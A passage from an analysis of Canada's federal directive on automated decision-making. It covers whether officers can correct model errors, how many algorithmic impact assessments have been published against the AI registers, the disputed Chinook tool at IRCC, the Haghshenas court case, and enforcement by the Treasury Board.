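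4. The team completes the second AIA and publishes it. Officers take the training, and the deputy head approves the system.
5. The department posts its general explanation online. It puts a notice on the application form and in its other service channels, with directions to the explanation.

An applicant then submits a typed form and a poor-quality scan of a doctor's letter. The model doesn't recognise the letter and recommends denial for lack of medical evidence. An officer who opens the scan can override the recommendation and approve the benefit, but will probably refuse it if they rely on the model's summary instead.

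In that case, the refusal letter must say that missing medical evidence was the main factor, that the model recommended denial, and how the officer used the recommendation. It must also tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. The applicant can then see the mistake and point to the doctor's letter. With only a general explanation of the system, the applicant might never have found the mistake.

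### Can officers correct the system?

This example depends on whether the officer catches the error. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people often cannot correct the algorithms they oversee. On this view, a rule requiring human oversight can make a flawed system seem legitimate without improving its decisions.

The argument applies to Levels III and IV. An officer can have full authority to override a recommendation and still have no good way to tell whether it is wrong. Checking it properly may mean rereading the whole file, which removes much of the time saving that justified the system. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

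Training helps, because an officer who knows that the model struggles with poor scans will be more likely to open the attachment. But it can only cover weaknesses that the department already knows about. In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, also calls for explainable decisions, a clear interface, and operators with suitable expertise and intentions. The EDPS (2026) has since turned this work into a checklist that EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. The Canadian rules deal with expertise and explanation but say little about interfaces or officers' incentives.

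The draft would also require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use them to find and correct problems. The final text has two clauses between monitoring and data quality where the draft had one, so TBS may have split this duty in two. Such records would be useful, but they can't show how many errors officers miss.

Suppose the benefits model recommends 1,000 denials in a month, and 100 of them are wrong. Officers override 40 recommendations, 30 of them correctly, and the other 10 overrides give people a benefit they aren't entitled to. The officers appear to be reviewing the recommendations, but 70 people still lose a benefit they were entitled to because an officer followed a bad recommendation. Some of the 70 may complain, but people who are ill or don't understand the refusal may not. If there were no overrides, the department couldn't tell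 from the record whether the model was excellent or officers were approving its recommendations without checking them.

Outcome monitoring could find the missing cases if the department designed it to. For example, other officers could decide a random sample of the 960 refused applications without seeing the model's recommendation. In a sample of 100, they should find about seven wrongful refusals. The department could then compare that error rate with the rate for officers working without the model, which is the most important comparison for judging whether the system makes decisions worse. The draft requires scheduled monitoring but not a blind check like this.

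Green's argument therefore seems largely right about the final-decision rule's ability to catch errors. The rule also makes an identifiable official responsible for a refusal and lets that person consider facts the model never received. But a department that wants to know whether its officers are correcting the system will have to measure this.

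## Do departments comply, and what escapes the directive?

Public records don't show how many federal systems the directive covers, so outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate. Departments had published 22 AIAs by August 2024 and at least four more by March 2026, while the government's register of its AI systems has more than 400 entries. Much of the difference is probably not due to noncompliance. But each department decides for itself whether a system is in scope, and at least one of those decisions, in immigration, is open to serious doubt.

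### The published assessments

Publication of AIAs started slowly. Early in the directive's life, the portal held a single AIA, from the Treasury Board itself, according to a Globe and Mail report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The Treasury Board replied that each institution was responsible for publishing its own and that more would follow. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports 22 published AIAs, nearly half of them for systems used by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC).

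Later additions include Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay*, which covers a search tool for the government's pay advisers, and the assessments of the last three systems in the table below. The total should therefore have reached at least 26 by the end of March 2026, unless departments removed some. The table lists twelve assessments for which the Open Government Portal gives both a release date and a date of last change.

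| System | Department | AIA released | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArriveCAN proof of vaccination | Public Health Agency | 27 Oct 2021 | 21 Nov 2024 |
| Visitor visa triage | IRCC | 21 Jan 2022 | 27 Jan 2025 |
| Visitor records | IRCC | 7 Oct 2022 | 21 Feb 2025 |
| Mental health benefit | Veterans Affairs | 9 Dec 2022 | 20 Nov 2024 |
| Privately sponsored refugees | IRCC | 16 Dec 2022 | 22 Nov 2024 |
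| International Experience Canada work permits | IRCC | 7 Nov 2023 | 22 Nov 2024 |
| Disability benefits | Veterans Affairs | 8 Jan 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 |
| Knockri staffing pilot | TBS | 28 Feb 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 |
| Backlog of pay cases | Public Services and Procurement | 18 Apr 2024 | 5 Mar 2025 |
| Remote Reporting (border) | Border Services Agency | 13 Nov 2024 | 2 Feb 2026 |
| Passport facial recognition | IRCC | 20 Aug 2025 | 20 Aug 2025 |
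| Study permit extensions | IRCC | 12 Nov 2025 | 31 Mar 2026 |

The date an Open Government Portal record last changed is poor evidence that a department looked at its system again. Judged by these dates, nearly all departments appear to have updated their assessments, as the directive requires, but six of the twelve records changed within the same three days of November 2024, across four departments. General tidying of the portal is a much more likely cause than six simultaneous reassessments. IRCC added keywords for Gender-based Analysis Plus to the record for study permit extensions at some point after its release, which may mean it added the analysis itself or only the labels.

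At least four of these systems show some sign of a published peer review. IRCC attached the label "Peer Review" to its records for International Experience Canada and passport facial recognition. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the visa triage system. Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's computer networks and data centres, reviewed the visitor records system, and IRCC published the result as *Peer Review by Shared Services Canada* (2026). Both reviewers are outside IRCC, as TBS recommends, but within the federal government.

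### Comparing the total with the registers

Two inventories of government AI are much longer than the list of AIAs. One is the TAG Register, which Joanna Redden, an associate professor at Western University, built from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. In April 2024 it listed 303 automated tools, 95% of them used by federal agencies, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. That is about 288 federal tools, compared with 22 AIAs on the portal that year.

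The government released its own AI Register in November 2025, covering systems that 42 institutions are exploring, developing or using (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. If all 26 AIAs matched entries in the register, they would account for about 6% of it.

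That figure says little about compliance, because many of the other systems don't need an AIA:

- **Unfinished systems.** Departments listed 44% of the systems as in development and 39%, or about 160, as in production. A department needs to publish its AIA only before production.
- **No decision about a client.** The register includes tools for translation, legal research and spotting oil spills.
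- **Old systems.** Some entries date from as early as 1994, long before the directive's April 2020 cut-off.
- **Excluded bodies.** The Canada Revenue Agency has a system in the register that looks for fraudulent transactions, but the agency is outside the directive.

The number of AI systems that need an AIA may be closer to the number of AIAs published than the raw totals suggest. Software that helps make decisions about people almost always uses personal information. Das and colleagues found that 21.4% of the registered systems use it and another 24.4% have no stated data practices, which gives a rough estimate of 88 to 187 systems that might need an AIA. If 39% of those are in production, the same share as in the whole register, the range falls to between 34 and 73. Some of these will be exempt because of their age or owner.

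This estimate could easily be wrong. It leaves out decisions about businesses, which may involve no personal information, and it assumes that systems using personal information reach production at the average rate. The register covers only AI, while the directive also applies to simple rule-based software. The 42 institutions are also a minority of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies, though the directive does not apply to all of the rest.

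Das and colleagues report that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but such systems can still affect the public, because an officer who decides about a member of the public is also an internal user. Employment and Social Development Canada, for example, has a system that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The Border Services Agency has one that identifies "pre-determined areas of concern" in security screening. Both descriptions resemble TBS's examples of systems in scope, although the second system could qualify for the national security exemption.

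The register would be much more useful for checking compliance if each entry stated whether the directive applies and linked to the AIA. The fields that Das and colleagues describe, such as a system's status, users, data sources and vendor, include neither. The government calls the current register an early version and planned public consultations on it for 2026. According to the OECD, the government compiled the register partly from AIAs, along with access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The register is therefore not an independent check.

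Das and colleagues found that departments rarely described how they train staff to interpret a system's output, and that many entries mentioned no limitations or possible errors. They argue that these omissions present AI as a reliable tool and leave little sign of decisions that someone might want to contest. Their evidence is the wording of the entries, so it doesn't show that departments lack training or safeguards in practice.

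### Visa triage and Chinook

IRCC has published more AIAs than any other department, but it also uses the system whose exclusion from the directive is most disputed. It published an AIA for its visa triage system in January 2022, according to the Open Government Portal. The triage system sorts visitor applications from abroad by risk, which affects how officers handle them and how quickly.

Chinook has no such status. IRCC has used this tool since 2018 to condense complicated application files so that officers can decide faster. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, describe the objections of immigration lawyers and advocates, who say officers sometimes relied on the condensed information instead of reading the full application. They also say officers used standard refusal templates that had little to do with the applicant's evidence. IRCC answers that Chinook is a tool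 based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI, and makes no decisions.

The directive also covers non-AI software that only helps an officer decide, for instance by summarising a client's information, so it may apply even if those points are all true.

IRCC has two better arguments. The first is that Chinook came into use two years before the April 2020 cut-off, which would exempt it unless the department has significantly modified it since. The second is that Chinook might do nothing that requires judgment. If it copies the same fields from every application into a spreadsheet, it is closer to a filing system than to a summary. The argument is much weaker if Chinook selects what an officer sees or flags some applications for attention. Outsiders would need Chinook's version history and a description of each function to test these arguments. An AIA would provide some of that information, but a department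 completes one only after deciding that the directive applies.

The triage system has a published assessment and a peer review. The tool that may determine which parts of a file an officer reads has no assessment under the directive, even though both can influence the same application. A visa applicant could therefore read everything published about the triage system and still know little about how the officer read the file.

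Das and colleagues compared the triage system's AIA and peer review with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Applicants tried to work out the decision criteria from each other's results, which suggests that the published documents didn't contain what they wanted to know. The researchers also found that long waits, and uncertainty about them, were a large part of applicants' experience, and that the AIA doesn't adequately capture this harm. People who post on Reddit about a visa are probably more frustrated than the average applicant, and they usually can't tell which software handled their file. The finding about waiting is still a fair criticism of the AIA, because triage changes the order and speed of processing.

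### What the Federal Court decided

The Federal Court considered Chinook in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a challenge to the refusal of a work permit. The applicant argued that IRCC's use of Chinook made the decision unfair and that nobody had shown the software to be reliable. The court dismissed the case, finding that a visa officer had made the decision and that a judge must ask whether a decision was fair and reasonable regardless of whether AI contributed to it.

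This reasoning leaves the directive with almost no effect in court. The directive requires safeguards even when software only assists an officer, but under *Haghshenas* the officer's involvement largely answers the objection to the software. An applicant who proved that IRCC should have completed an AIA for Chinook would still have to show that the refusal itself was unfair or unreasonable.

The court's approach is useful because a judge can catch some errors without knowing how the software works. If a summary left out an important bank statement and the officer then refused the application for lack of funds, a judge could see the mistake by comparing the reasons with the full file. But this only catches errors that are visible in a single case. If a tool made officers slightly more likely to refuse applicants from one country, each refusal could look reasonable on its own, and only data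 on thousands of cases would reveal the pattern. The directive's rules on bias testing and monitoring are meant for that kind of problem, but applicants can't easily enforce them.

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raised this lack of a direct remedy in *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision-Making* (2021). An ordinary appeal or court review may be enough for someone whose refusal was badly reasoned, but only if they know that an automated system was involved. If the department wrongly classed the system as out of scope, it won't have sent them the notice that the directive requires.

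### Self-assessment, late publication and outside influence

Courts are unlikely to settle questions of scope, so the department's own judgment matters a great deal. Leaving the decision to the department is practical because it knows what its software does, has lawyers to consult, and can ask TBS for help. TBS would need far more staff to examine every spreadsheet and chatbot in the government. But a department saves itself work by finding that a system is out of scope, and nothing in TBS's guidance on scope requires it to publish that finding or the reasons for it. A short public note for borderline cases like Chinook would take little work and would let others challenge the reasoning.

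Publication can also come too late to influence a project. In its third review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed the timing of AIA release as a challenge, and the 2023 amendments then required departments to publish the AIA before launching a system. The portal's release dates alone don't show whether departments obey this rule, because they don't show when each system went into use. Each entry in the AI Register has a date and a status, so a researcher could compare the register with the portal and look for systems that were in production before their AIA appeared.

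Even when a department publishes on time, the public sees the AIA only when the system is nearly finished. Redden told CTV News there should be "far more public debate about what kinds of systems should be in use". A department that consults nobody loses some mitigation points, but it can still complete the form and launch the system.

Parliament never passed the government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Even if it had, the act would have provided little outside check on departments because, as Redden pointed out, it would mostly not have applied to the government's own use of AI.

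### Who enforces the directive?

The Office of the Chief Information Officer, a branch of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), oversees departments' compliance and maintains the questionnaire, according to TBS guidance updated on 28 May 2026. The office also helps departments interpret the questions and publish the results. This probably makes departments more willing to ask for advice, but it also means that the office has often helped with the work it oversees.

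The possible penalties are broad. Besides the measures in the Financial Administration Act, TBS's proposals for the fourth review cite the government's Framework for the Management of Compliance, which has separate appendices on consequences for institutions and for individuals. Neither TBS's guidance on the AIA nor its main index of pages about AI in government mentions a department penalized under the directive. TBS wouldn't necessarily announce a penalty in either place, so this is only weak evidence about how often it uses these powers.

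In the same proposals, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said it wanted to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that it wasn't satisfied with the information it had. It proposed four changes:

| Proposal (fall 2024) | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|
| The responsible assistant deputy minister approves the AIA | Partly confirmed: the May 2026 guidance requires departments to approve their AIAs when they review them |
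| The same official approves a summary of how the system is fair, effective, transparent and compliant, and sends it to TBS before launch | Probable: the guidance refers to a reporting requirement with the same section number, 6.5.2 |
| The Chief Information Officer monitors implementation and recommends actions to departments | Unclear, though the office already oversees compliance |
| TBS publishes an annual summary of departments' reports | Unclear |

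The June 2026 version of the Government of Canada's index, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, contained no annual summary. TBS may have published one elsewhere, or it may have been too early for one, since the transition period for older systems seems to have ended only that month.

The compliance summary would be an improvement, because a named senior official would have to tell TBS that a system meets the rules before anyone uses it. But a department would write one only for a system it considers in scope. If IRCC believes Chinook is outside the directive, it would not send a summary, and an annual report based on these summaries could show perfect compliance without mentioning Chinook. To find such cases, TBS would have to compare the summaries with the AI Register and ask departments about any listed systems that have no summary.

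The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already relies on the register to answer questions about transparency. Its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing note for its minister, presents the register as the way the public can see where and how institutions use AI. Using the register to look for missing AIAs as well would take little extra data.

### Digital Transformation Canada

A reorganisation may affect who does this work. On 3 September 2026, Mark Carney announced Digital Transformation Canada, a federal organisation meant to improve how the government develops, buys and uses technology. It will combine Shared Services Canada with "selected functions" from TBS and two other departments (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada*, 2026). Its chief executive is Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, and it reports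 to Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for government transformation.

It isn't clear whether oversight of the directive will be among the functions that move. The announced priorities are mostly about delivery: sharing digital systems across departments, giving public servants better tools, and buying more from Canadian technology companies. In late November, Lightbound said the office would work to make federal websites more user-friendly (Morrison, 2026, *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly*). That fits an organisation that builds services and leaves the rules to the Treasury Board. If the oversight team moved, the same organisation would both promote AI across government and check whether departments had assessed it properly. Shared Services Canada has already reviewed one of IRCC's systems, so some of this overlap will exist anyway.

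The new organisation could make compliance harder to track even if oversight stays at TBS. Many departments may use one shared system to make different decisions. Because lending a system for a different service counts as a significant modification, that system could need several AIAs. Das and colleagues found that several departments had already adopted or adapted a chatbot from the federal broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. A chatbot that answers staff questions at the regulator may not need an assessment, but a department that uses it to summarise benefit applications would need one.
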